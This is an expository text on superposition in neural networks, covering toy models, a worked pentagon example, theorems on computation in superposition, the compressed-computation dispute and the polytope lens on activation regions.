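In a related toy model by Scherlis and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, sharing a dimension can help only if a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from occasional large values, is above 3. Being rare is one way for a feature to meet this condition. If a feature is zero except on a share p of the inputs, where it is equally likely to be 1 or −1, its kurtosis is 1/p, which is above 3 when p is below 1/3.

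Elhage and colleagues also trained many models with two features and one dimension, varying how rare the features were and how important the second one was. The second feature was either missing, alone in the dimension, or sharing it with the first, with sharp borders between these outcomes. They calculated the losses for the three corresponding solutions and found a similar pattern, with abrupt changes in which solution was best, but they compared only those three. In a version of the model without biases, Tom McGrath found another regime for common and important features, where both directions have the same sign and the dimension holds a blend of the two features.

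Besides causing ordinary errors, interference can produce a large false signal on an important feature when many other inputs each change slightly. Elhage and colleagues calculated the most damaging small changes and found that these changes did more than three times as much harm once superposition had formed. Penalising the size of the hidden activations removed the superposition, but the model then rebuilt its inputs less accurately.

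### A pentagon in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. This version is idealised and does not use a trained model's weights. It has five unit directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and every output unit has a bias of −0.309.

| Feature | Horizontal coordinate | Vertical coordinate | Output when only feature 1 is active | Output when features 1 and 3 are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
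| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.691 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.951 | 0 | 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0.588 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.588 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.951 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each coordinate is a neuron. Features 1, 2 and 5 raise the horizontal coordinate, and features 3 and 4 lower it. Every feature except the first changes the vertical coordinate. Neither axis has a simple label, although each feature has a definite direction.

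Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and directions two steps apart have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809. If feature 1 is active at full strength, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The bias lowers the two false readings of 0.309 to zero and the true reading to 0.691, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

Features 1 and 3 are both neighbours of feature 2. When both are active, output unit 2 receives 0.309 from each, and a false reading of 0.309 remains after the bias is added. Features 1 and 3 each subtract 0.809 from the other's reading, so their outputs drop to zero. The model's output therefore shows only feature 2, which is inactive. A different way of reading the features would not help, because directions 1 and 3 add up to the point (0.191, 0.588), which is also where feature 2 lands on its own at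 a strength of 0.618.

So the scheme depends on sparsity. If five features are each independently active 5 percent of the time, two or more are active in 2.3 percent of inputs, compared with 81 percent if each is active half the time.

Some pairs of features can be active together without error. If neighbours 1 and 2 are both active, each adds 0.309 to the other, which exactly offsets the bias, and both outputs are 1. This helps explain what Elhage and colleagues found when they made certain features always appear together. Training put these features at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. When space was very short, it merged them into a single direction. Features that never appeared together ended up pointing in opposite directions.

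### Every reading is a cut

Output unit 1 is on when the horizontal coordinate of h is above 0.309. Its boundary is a vertical line across the hidden plane, passing through the points where feature 2 or feature 5 is active alone at full strength. Rotating this line in steps of 72 degrees gives the boundaries of the other four units. The five lines form a five-pointed star whose tips are the end points of the feature directions.

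These units are neurons in the sense used so far, so the geometry of boundaries applies to them. Five lines in general position divide the plane into 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 regions, so only 16 of the 32 combinations of on and off can occur. All the units are off in the middle of the star. One unit is on in each of its five arms, and two or three neighbouring units are on in each of the ten regions outside it. No region has only units 1 and 3 on, which is the combination needed to indicate features 1 and 3 correctly.

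Superposition therefore needs thresholds to work. The dot product with a feature's direction includes interference from neighbouring features, and separating the real feature from that interference requires a boundary perpendicular to the direction and some distance from the origin. The bias sets that distance, which determines how much interference the unit filters out and how much of the true signal it loses. In the pentagon, for example, feature 1 alone at a strength of 0.3 produces no output. Lengthening the directions can restore the readings of strong features. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a single feature at full strength gives an output of 1. In the pentagons Elhage and colleagues trained, the lengths of the directions also adjust to compensate for the bias.

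This makes the direction view more compatible with the geometric view than it seems. A direction affects the output only because something reads it, and the position of the boundary determines which inputs count. This is true even if, as a supporter of directions would say, the meaning belongs to the direction and the boundary perpendicular to it is only a tool for reading.

### Hidden layers with real neurons

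The pentagon shows that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, but it cannot explain mixed neurons, because the toy model's hidden layer has no neurons in the strict sense. That layer is linear, so its axes are arbitrary and it has no privileged basis. Rotating all five directions by the same angle changes every coordinate in the table but leaves WᵀW, and hence the output, unchanged.

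Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a variant with a ReLU in the hidden layer as well, h = ReLU(Wx), which fixes the axes. This model had ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden neurons. Such models were hard to train, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each sparsity level and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons represent |
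|---|---|
| 50 percent or more | Each represents one feature |
| 20 to 50 percent | Three represent one feature each, and two share three features |
| About 15 percent | Two represent one feature each, and three share five features |
| About 12 percent | One represents one feature, and four share six features |
| 5 to 8 percent | All five share eight features |
| 4 percent or less | Each feature uses a pair of neurons |

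Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons appear in the same small network. As features become sparser, the most important ones are the last to lose a dedicated neuron. The five neurons form ten pairs, and in the sparsest case each pair represents one of the ten features. Each neuron belongs to four pairs, so it responds to four features.

An idealised version of this code also depends on thresholds. Suppose each feature activates its two neurons equally and has a direction of length 1. Two features then overlap by ½ if they share a neuron and by 0 otherwise. When only one feature is active, a bias of −½ on every output removes the false readings. But if the features for neurons 1 and 2 and for neurons 3 and 4 are both active, the output for neurons 1 and 3 receives ½ from each, which leaves a false reading of ½ after the bias.

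The variant is rather artificial, because its hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task. If the hidden layer has a bias, training raises it until all the neurons stay on and behave linearly. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires the hidden ReLU. In these networks, neurons again changed from pure to mixed as the features became rarer.

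### Geometry and proof

Many of the toy models' arrangements are remarkably regular. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. For unit directions this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In the pentagon each feature gets

1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1/2.5 = ⅖

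In trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, features clustered at a few fractions of a dimension per feature, including ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles and ½ for pairs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the inverse measure, features per dimension, which is 2.5 for the pentagon. The paper treats interference as the distortion a network incurs in exchange for capacity.

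Elhage and colleagues suspected that the regular shapes were partly specific to their toy model. In 2026, two groups proved parts of this picture mathematically.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain where the fractions come from. They study the matrix WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on how the features are numbered. Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. WWᵀ stretches the plane by a factor of 3/2 and the line by a factor of 2. The reciprocals, ⅔ and ½, are the features' shares of a dimension. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the toy model's capacity is fully used, each feature lies entirely within a subspace that WWᵀ stretches evenly. Their classification covers the triangles, polygons and antiprisms of the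 earlier experiments.

They also distinguish two reasons for features to overlap. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions just because texts rarely discuss both, and an interpreter would want to undo that overlap. The days of the week might share dimensions because their order matters, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Interference of this kind carries information, which a list of seven separate directions would lose. A neuron that responds to both Monday and Tuesday is therefore harder to interpret, since the mixture may be part of how the network represents a week.

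In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) ask how many features can be active before thresholds fail. They use the same formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with features that are either on or off, and the thresholds work when the nonzero outputs are exactly the active features. For n features in m dimensions, if the active features are random and the directions are spread out evenly enough, up to the order of m/log n features can be active. If the thresholds have to work for every possible combination of active features, the best arrangements allow only the order of √m. For 4,096 dimensions and a million features, these limits are about 300 and 64, leaving out constant factors.

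The gap between the worst case and a random combination comes from how interference adds up. In well-spread arrangements, each overlap is about 1/√m in size. With k active features, the worst case is that all the overlaps have the same sign and add up to k/√m, which is comparable to the signal once k is close to √m. In a random combination, the signs mostly cancel and the total is closer to √(k/m). The logarithm accounts for the chance that at least one of the n units has unusually high interference.

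Trained toy models had well-spread directions and small negative biases, and there are now proofs that this combination identifies the active features. The proofs also show that wide layers can tolerate many more active features than the pentagon, which fails with two. However, Ivanitskiy and colleagues do not recover each feature's strength, and a proof about suitable directions does not establish that a language model has them.

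Some methods of reading features are more powerful than thresholds. Shi and colleagues compare methods by how wide a layer must be for k features to be active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly as k². Methods from compressed sensing, which search for the sparsest explanation of each activation vector, need a width that grows in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor. An outside observer using these methods might in principle recover features that one layer of ReLU neurons could not.

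### Evidence from trained language models

Before the toy model, Arora and colleagues proposed that the embedding of a word with several meanings is a combination of vectors for the separate meanings. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of "tie", whose embedding includes one component close to words for clothing and another close to words for competition records. This supports the idea that directions are added together, but it does not require more directions than dimensions, at least for any one word.

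Elhage and colleagues rely on a match between their models and earlier observations of real ones. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. That layer may have to distinguish uses of the same word, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and each such feature would be very rare. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth, as one would expect if later features are more specific and therefore rarer. These predictions could have failed, but they concern polysemantic neurons, which can have other causes, so they are indirect evidence about the number of features.

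The most quantitative evidence concerns how a model's loss, its average prediction error, depends on its width, m. If directions are spread evenly, their squared overlaps average 1/m, and Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss in a strongly superposed toy model should fall in the same proportion. Shi and colleagues report that the same researchers fitted open-weight language models of different widths and found that the loss falls as m to the power −0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04. On that fit, doubling the width reduces the width-dependent part of the loss to 53 percent of its previous value, compared with a predicted 50 percent. The fitted exponent is close to the predicted −1, but the difference is more than twice the stated uncertainty.

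Liu and colleagues treat tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, as the features. They look for interference in the final layer, which has one vector for each token. In the smaller Llama 3 model, about 128,000 of these vectors share a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular and some must overlap. This is the clearest case of crowding in a working language model, but engineers chose the vocabulary, and calling a token a feature in the same sense as "mentions a dog" is an interpretation. The match in exponents also does not show that interference causes the loss in the rest of the network. Showing that would require changing the interference and finding that the loss changes as predicted.

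In the middle layers, where interpretability researchers most want an answer, the direct test also involves counting features. A single decoder would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions, each to the accuracy that Shi and colleagues require. Sparse autoencoders produce lists of features that long, but the researcher who trains them chooses the length.

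## One boundary serving several features at once

A layer computes new features as well as storing old ones. For example, an image classifier combines "floppy ear" and "snout" into "dog". Researchers call this computation in superposition when the layer computes more such functions than it has neurons and relies on few features being active at a time. Each output unit in the pentagon had a boundary for reading one feature, whereas a neuron that computes in superposition has a boundary that is used for many features and isn't specific to any of them.

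### Removing a corner

Suppose two features, a and b, are each either 0 or 1, so the four possible inputs are the corners of a square. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) has the boundary a + b = 1, which is the diagonal through (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its pre-activation is −1 at (0, 0), 0 at the two corners on the line, and 1 at (1, 1). The neuron therefore fires only when both features are present. It computes logical AND on these inputs, and "detects a and b" is a fair label for it.

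If the neuron adds up ten features with the same bias of −1, its possible inputs are the 1,024 corners of a ten-dimensional cube. The neuron is off at the 11 corners where at most one feature is active, and on at the other 1,013. If no more than two features are ever active together, it fires only for the 45 possible pairs. All 45 corners are the same distance from the boundary, so the neuron outputs 1 for each, and we can't tell from the output which pair is present.

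### Reading one pair from many neurons

A group of such neurons can identify the pair. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give each neuron its own random selection of features. To read "a and b", they average the outputs of all the neurons whose selections contain both. These neurons all fire when a and b are active, but when a is active with an unrelated feature c, only those whose selections also contain c fire.

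For example, if there are 1,000 features and 5,000 neurons, and each neuron includes each feature with probability 1/10, then a neuron adds up about 100 features, and about 50 neurons include both a and b. The average output of those 50 neurons depends on which other features are active.

| Active features | Average reading of "a and b" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a, b and one other | 1.1 | 1 |
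| a and one other | 0.1 | 0 |
| two others | 0.01 | 0 |
| a and five others | 0.5 | 0 |

These are expected values, and the third typically varies by about 0.04 by chance. When only two features are active, a cut-off at ½ gives the right answer almost every time. The scheme needs sparsity because each further active feature adds about 0.1 to the reading, making it unreliable at around six active features.

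The 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take about a hundred times as many neurons as the 5,000 used here. The saving depends on the number of features. With only 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, so one neuron per pair would take fewer than 5,000 neurons.

Each of the 50 neurons behind "a and b" fires for about 4,950 different pairs. If exactly two features are active and all pairs are equally common, a researcher who infers "a and b" from one of these neurons firing will be wrong about 4,949 times out of 4,950. A careless test can still seem to confirm the label, because the neuron does fire whenever a and b are both present. Switching the neuron off would not reveal its role either, because this lowers the reading for "a and b" only from 1 to 0.98 and has equally slight effects on thousands of other pairs. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog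 noses and metal poles might also belong to many overlapping groups, each with a definite function.

### What Hänni and colleagues prove

The general theorem assumes features that are 0 or 1 and a fixed limit on how many are active at once. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a large enough number of features m, a single layer can make the "and" of every pair of features readable to within a chosen error ε using on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons. Giving each pair its own neuron would take about m²/2 neurons.

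In the proof, each neuron includes a given feature with probability log²m/√d, where d is the number of neurons, so the probability falls as the layer gets wider. An unrelated active feature adds roughly this probability to a reading, so the error also shrinks as d grows. The expected number of neurons that include both features of a given pair is d × (log²m/√d)² = log⁴m, which is enough to average over.

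This result describes growth rates and gives little guidance about layers of realistic size. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, taking logarithms to base 2. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which is only 20 times as many, and dividing log⁸m by ε² for an error of 0.1 would make it larger than the number of pairs. The example with 5,000 neurons suggests that the formula is pessimistic, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

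If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer first has to read them through their overlapping directions, and the required width grows as √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Each neuron's weight vector is then the sum of the reading directions of all the features in its selection. The neuron's boundary is perpendicular to that sum, which generally doesn't point in the direction of any one feature.

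Requiring readings to be close to 0 or 1 is stricter than requiring a hyperplane to separate all the inputs that have a feature from all those that lack it, because a hyperplane can do that with almost no margin. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can each be separable in this weaker sense while no MLP layer can make their "and" separable, so a boundary in the right place is not always enough for the next step of a computation.

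Errors also build up over many layers. To control them, the researchers alternate computing layers with layers that push slightly wrong values back towards 0 and 1. They state that a network of width around m^(2/3)s² can then imitate a circuit of m logic gates per layer on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, if at most s values are active at every stage. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is still a sketch.

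A further theorem shows that untrained layers with random weights and no biases also make every pairwise "and" readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d. To read the "and" of features a and b, Hänni and colleagues take the average output of the neurons where a and b have weights of the same sign and subtract the average output of those where the signs differ. When both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. For weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the two averages are then 0.80 and 0.33. When only one feature is active, both averages are 0.40, so the difference is zero.

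Being able to read "a and b" from a layer does not show that training put it there, because random mixing followed by a ReLU is enough to make it readable.

### How many neurons an arbitrary list needs

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network design that must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise "ands" by changing only its parameters. They get a lower bound by counting the possible lists. A million outputs can come in 1,000,000! different orders, and distinguishing between them takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 2.3 million parameters, or a square weight matrix for about 1,520 neurons.

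In general, the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A network with a fixed number of square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter therefore needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. The bound on parameters holds for any activation function, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. It also holds if the network gets a fixed share of inputs, below half, wrong. Shi and colleagues point out that this share counts only inputs that activate a pair on the list. On most other two-feature inputs every answer is "no", so a network that always outputs zero would do well if those inputs counted too.

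Storing m′ features when few are active takes only the order of log m′ dimensions, far fewer than the number of neurons needed to compute them. With n neurons, a network of this kind can compute at most about n²/log n outputs, again leaving out constants. This limit applies to a design that has to handle every possible list. One particular function may need far fewer neurons, which is why the all-pairs layer of Hänni and colleagues can be narrower than the bound without contradicting it. There is only one all-pairs task, so the layer's parameters don't have to specify which task to compute.

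Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their bound. These networks have a fixed number of layers and on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, and they compute every output exactly if at most two inputs are active. With v active inputs, the width grows by a factor of about v2ᵛ log m, where m is the number of input features. The v2ᵛ part is 160 for five active inputs and 10,240 for ten, so the construction is practical only for very sparse features.

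Hänni and colleagues give each input a random set of neurons and compute each pair of inputs with the neurons their sets share. Adler and Shavit mostly give each output a random set instead, which they call an output channel, and connect both of the output's inputs to it. A neuron in the channels for "a and b" and "c and d" computes ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1), so it fires for those two pairs and also for four unwanted ones, such as a with c. Averaging over each channel dilutes these false signals, and a later threshold removes them.

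Output channels work well when each input contributes to few outputs. Adler and Shavit set the limit at the fourth root of the number of outputs, m′, which is about 31 for a million outputs. An input that contributes to more outputs than that would be in too many channels, so they handle it separately.

### Reading the code in small trained networks

These designs matter more to an interpreter if training produces something similar. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for output channels in small networks that they trained on logical formulas, including formulas that combine "ands" of pairs of inputs. Most of the networks had a single hidden layer. The researchers' hypothesis, feature channel coding, is that a network represents each feature with a particular set of neurons, called its code, and computes by sending the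 relevant inputs to the same set.

The researchers read the codes from the signs of the weights. If inputs a and b both have positive weights at neurons 1, 4 and 6, for instance, the shared pattern suggests a channel for "a and b". Neuron 4 may also belong to other channels, and in one trained network a single neuron served four "ands". Telling which inputs belong together therefore requires comparing the patterns across several neurons. The researchers used these patterns to recover a formula from the weights without looking at the network's activations.

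The networks' error increased with the number of clauses in the formula, as one would expect if more channels have to share the same neurons. But polysemantic neurons appeared even when there were fewer features than neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason features share them.

The inputs to these networks already had names, so a matching pattern of signs could be translated directly into a formula. In the middle of a language model, the inputs are residual-stream coordinates, which have no such names, so someone would have to find the input features before looking for channels between them.

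Training can also produce other arrangements. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model trained on the all-pairs task, where neurons were scarce but parameters plentiful. Shi and colleagues recount that in the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues, a feature can excite an unrelated output through one neuron while a second neuron inhibits that output. The output's ReLU then removes any negative remainder. The second neuron cancels the first neuron's side effect, but listing the features it responds to would not reveal this role.

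### The compressed computation dispute

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its task was to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons, so the neurons apparently had to compute only the ReLU part. They called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

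The trained network had a lower error than the obvious way to use 50 neurons, which is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. For inputs between −1 and 1, an ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6, so the average for that approach over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.083.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, an argument they first posted online in June 2025, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network represented its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, with typical overlaps of about 0.03. The residual connection therefore returned each input with a little of the others mixed in. To get the right answer, the neurons had to correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real target was

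ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of small numbers that describes the mixing.

Part of the neurons' task was therefore linear, and the advantage depended on that part. When the researchers set M to zero, the network did no better than it would by computing half the functions. A network that had already learned with the mixing lost its advantage after further training without it, so the mixing did more than help training find a good solution. Making M's entries larger improved the result until they reached about 0.03, and made it worse beyond that. The neurons' weights lay mostly within the 50 directions in which M was strongest.

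This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, although part of the result is still unexplained. The researchers built weights by hand from M alone, and these beat the 0.083 baseline but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs.

Stefan Heimersheim, a member of both teams, then helped produce a network that probably does compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection. When they trained the network with the usual squared error, it again learned half the functions and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

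The fourth-power penalty favours spreading error evenly across functions much more strongly than the squared penalty does. Errors of 1 and 0 on two functions add up to 1 under either penalty. Errors of 0.7 on both add up to 0.98 when squared, but only 0.48 when raised to the fourth power. With 50 neurons for 100 functions, spreading the error evenly requires functions to share neurons. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried gave a similar result.

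In the trained network, each feature strongly excites five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds strongly to 10 to 12 features. The large weights average 0.34 and the rest average −0.02. With no biases, a neuron fires strongly when any one of its features has a large positive value, whereas a neuron in the "and" scheme requires two.

To test whether these sets of neurons identify the features, the researchers moved the activations that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the strongest output. The feature is therefore identified by which neurons are active, and their exact activation strengths matter little.

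They also replaced the trained weights with a simplified version that keeps each feature's set of neurons but has only three adjustable numbers. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, while a network that computes half the functions had 28 times the trained network's loss. A different assignment of features to neurons, designed by hand to keep overlaps small, had about 1.12 times the loss.

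This last result matters most for labeling neurons. The 11 or so features that share a neuron need not have anything in common, because other groupings would have worked almost as well. If the dog-nose neuron arose this way, a search for a hidden similarity between noses and poles would find either nothing or a similarity that plays no part in the network.

The network is far from confirming the theory. It computes ReLUs of continuous values in a single layer, and its outputs are systematically too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of the correct 1. Small differences between its weights and those of the simplified version also remain unexplained. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its resemblance to the random codes of Hänni and colleagues suggestive.

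### Evidence from language models

Language models have many uses for operations like "and". To recall a fact about Marie Curie, for example, a model has to respond to the combination of first name and surname, since each name also belongs to many other people. There are many such combinations and each is rare, which makes them well suited to computation in superposition. But the demonstrations of such computation so far come from small networks with artificial tasks.

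Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found that small sets of neurons represent some pairs of adjacent words that no single neuron represents. This finding, which Hänni and colleagues cite, is the most relevant observation from real models. It fits the averaging scheme, but it doesn't show that a layer computes more combinations than it has neurons. Hänni and colleagues also cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slightly shifting an activation vector hardly changed the model's output. A network that corrects its own errors would behave this way, but they consider the result only weak evidence.

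The gated neurons in many language models can also compute an "and" more directly, by multiplying two weighted sums. If one sum is a and the other is b, each either 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when both are 1. The constructions with ReLU and a bias of −1 may therefore be the wrong model for how these networks combine features, even if the features do share neurons.

Samuel Marks found that probes can read the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of concepts from language models. If concepts a and b each take the value 0 or 1, their exclusive-or equals a + b − 2(a and b), so a probe can read it wherever it can read a, b and their "and". Since random layers already make every "and" readable, Hänni and colleagues suggest that such probes may be picking up combinations the model never uses. Testing this would require changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the later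 layers respond.

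## Regions between boundaries as the unit of meaning

If one boundary serves many features, knowing which side of it an input falls on reveals little. The full list of sides, one for each boundary in the network, narrows the input down much further. In 2022, Black and colleagues at the company Conjecture proposed looking for meaning in the regions that all the boundaries together mark off, an approach they called the polytope lens. A polytope is a flat-sided shape such as a polygon or a cube, though the ones in a network can extend forever in some directions.

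### Two complaints against directions

They make the familiar objection that many single neurons respond to unrelated things. They also object to directions, because in superposition a reading along one feature's direction picks up interference from others. In their example, one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both fire, a later neuron for cars can pass its threshold while neurons for the other four meanings stay off. This result depends on the neurons' thresholds, which a list of directions doesn't include.

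The second complaint is that scaling up a network's activations can change its answer, even though on the direction view a longer vector should represent more of the same thing. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in an image classifier, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

Suppose the activation vector is (2, 1) and the next layer has two neurons, ReLU(x + y − 1) and ReLU(x − 4). Their outputs are (2, 0). Doubling the activation vector gives outputs of (5, 0), which point in the same direction as (2, 0). Tripling it gives (8, 2), which points in a new direction because the second neuron has switched on.

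Black and colleagues attribute the effect to nonlinearity, but the biases matter more. Without the −1 and the −4, the outputs would be (3, 2) for the original vector and (9, 6) for the tripled one, which have the same direction. The same holds for any number of ReLU layers without biases, so scaling could never turn a cougar into a cheetah in such a network. Removing the ReLUs but keeping the biases gives (2, −2), (5, 0) and (8, 2), which all point in different directions. The scaling argument is therefore a good reason not to ignore biases, but it gives weaker support for regions in particular.

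The paper still treats directions as useful. It points out that a cheetah is still a big cat, and that other researchers had used directions to rebuild some of a network's circuits by hand. It aims to find the range of lengths over which a direction keeps its meaning.

### A name for every region

Black and colleagues identify each region by its activation pattern, which they call a spline code. The code has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, across the consecutive layers the researcher chooses. In the example above, (2, 1) and (4, 2) have the code 10, and (6, 3) has the code 11. A code identifies a region of the first chosen layer's input space. It also describes a path through the layers, since it shows which neurons pass a signal on.

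Parts of the idea were older. As the paper recounts, Nair and Hinton had described the regions as separate linear models in 2010, and Srivastava and colleagues had clustered the codes of a small digit classifier in 2015. The word "spline" comes from work by Balestriero and Baraniuk in 2018. A spline is a function that has a simple formula on each piece of its input space. A max-affine spline is the largest of several affine functions:

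z(x) = max(a₁x + b₁, a₂x + b₂, …)

For example, the largest of −2x − 1, 0 and 2x − 1 roughly approximates the curve x², and touches it at −1, 0 and 1. Taking the maximum selects the piece that applies at each x, so nobody has to specify it. A ReLU neuron is the case with two pieces, 0 and w·x + b. A layer is a list of such splines, and a network applies one list after another.

Balestriero and Baraniuk later extended this to smooth activation functions by replacing each 0 or 1 in the code with a probability, which makes the regions blend into one another. For example, at a pre-activation of 1, SiLU gives a weight of 0.73 to the "on" formula, whose value is 1, and 0.27 to the "off" formula, whose value is 0, so the output is 0.73.

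Two regions on either side of a neuron's boundary usually have codes that differ in one digit, and their maps differ only by what that neuron contributes. Black and colleagues infer that regions with similar codes apply similar maps, so their candidate for a feature is a group of nearby regions, with single regions as the "atoms" and groups as the "molecules". This inference holds only if the weights are moderate. Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, acknowledged in a later discussion that the maps of neighbouring regions can differ by any amount if the neuron whose boundary separates them has large enough weights.

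### Clusters with one meaning

The first of the paper's three predictions is that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions, each with a single meaning. Black and colleagues looked for such regions by clustering activation vectors from InceptionV1 and GPT2-small with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. Most of the clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state.

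They then clustered the codes, treating two codes as close if they differed in few digits. This also produced clusters with clear themes in GPT2-small, including references to figures and tables, decimal points in numbers and, in later layers, different words for the patients in a medical trial. They found it mildly surprising that this worked after they had discarded the sizes of the activations. But each digit still records which side of a hyperplane the vector is on, and thousands of these constraints together determine its position quite closely.

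These results show that a network places similar inputs near each other, but not that a polysemantic direction divides into regions that each have one meaning. Showing that would require sorting inputs by their position along a single such direction and finding a different theme in each stretch. Sharkey explained that the clustering used whole vectors, with 3,072 numbers per token in GPT2-small. HDBSCAN also leaves isolated points out of every cluster, so the themes describe only the inputs that formed groups.

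Black and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations of layer 4 of GPT2-small, which approximates every activation vector as a sum of 64 shared directions with non-negative weights. Most of these directions were monosemantic, and the same was true in InceptionV1, while the individual neurons still looked highly mixed. If meaning depended strongly on regions, the directions should also have mixed several themes, since each one crosses many boundaries. The experiment therefore supports the criticism of reading neurons as features but weakens the same criticism of directions.

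### Denser boundaries between classes

The second prediction is that training puts more boundaries between inputs with different meanings. To test it, Black and colleagues took pairs of images and counted the digits in which their codes differed. They divided this count by the straight-line distance between the activation vectors, because images of different classes are further apart and would have more boundaries between them anyway.

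In the trained InceptionV1, the density of boundaries was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. An untrained network showed no such difference. A Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, gave t = −14.7. The probability of so large a value arising by chance is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶, but a large sample can make even a tiny difference look this certain. The paper describes the difference as small, and its chart shows it on an axis that starts at 80 percent. The difference grew in later layers. This was expected, because two photographs of dogs can have quite different lines and curves, which early layers represent, but both will have fur and a dog's face.

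However, dividing by distance may not remove the whole effect of distance. Suppose all activation vectors have length 1 and the boundaries are random hyperplanes through the origin. Two vectors at an angle of 60 degrees are 1 apart, and a third of the hyperplanes separate them. At 90 degrees they are 1.41 apart, and half of the hyperplanes separate them. The density is then 0.354 instead of 0.333, or 6 percent higher for the more distant pair, even though the hyperplanes have no meaning. Real boundaries are not random, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the measured difference is due to geometry. The untrained network doesn't help much either. Black and colleagues report that different images produce the same output in it, possibly because of a quirk in their version of InceptionV1, so its vectors may never be far enough apart for the effect to appear.

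In a second test, which avoids comparing near pairs with distant ones, the researchers moved step by step from one image's activation vector to another's and estimated the local density along the way. In an early layer, the density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class kept changing. They call this trend relatively weak and the evidence tentative.

### Scaling up and scaling down

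The third prediction is about the cougar example. If boundaries limit the range over which a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should change where a scaled vector crosses many boundaries.

Black and colleagues scaled vectors in layer inception3a and found a peak in boundary density about halfway between the vector and the origin. The peak appeared in every direction they tried, even for random noise, but not in the untrained network. The boundaries seemed to form a shell around the origin, though Sharkey later clarified that they continue beyond the shell. Scaling a vector up moved it into areas with fewer and fewer boundaries, but many class changes still happened there. They concluded that the evidence only partly supported their prediction, and that dense boundaries mark only the inner limit of a direction's valid range.

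We should expect the outer half of this result from the geometry. If v is the activation vector and t is the scale factor, a neuron in the next layer has pre-activation t(w·v) + b, which is a straight line in t and crosses zero at most once. Neurons in later layers can switch on or off more often, but only a finite number of times, so beyond some length the scaled vector stays in one region.

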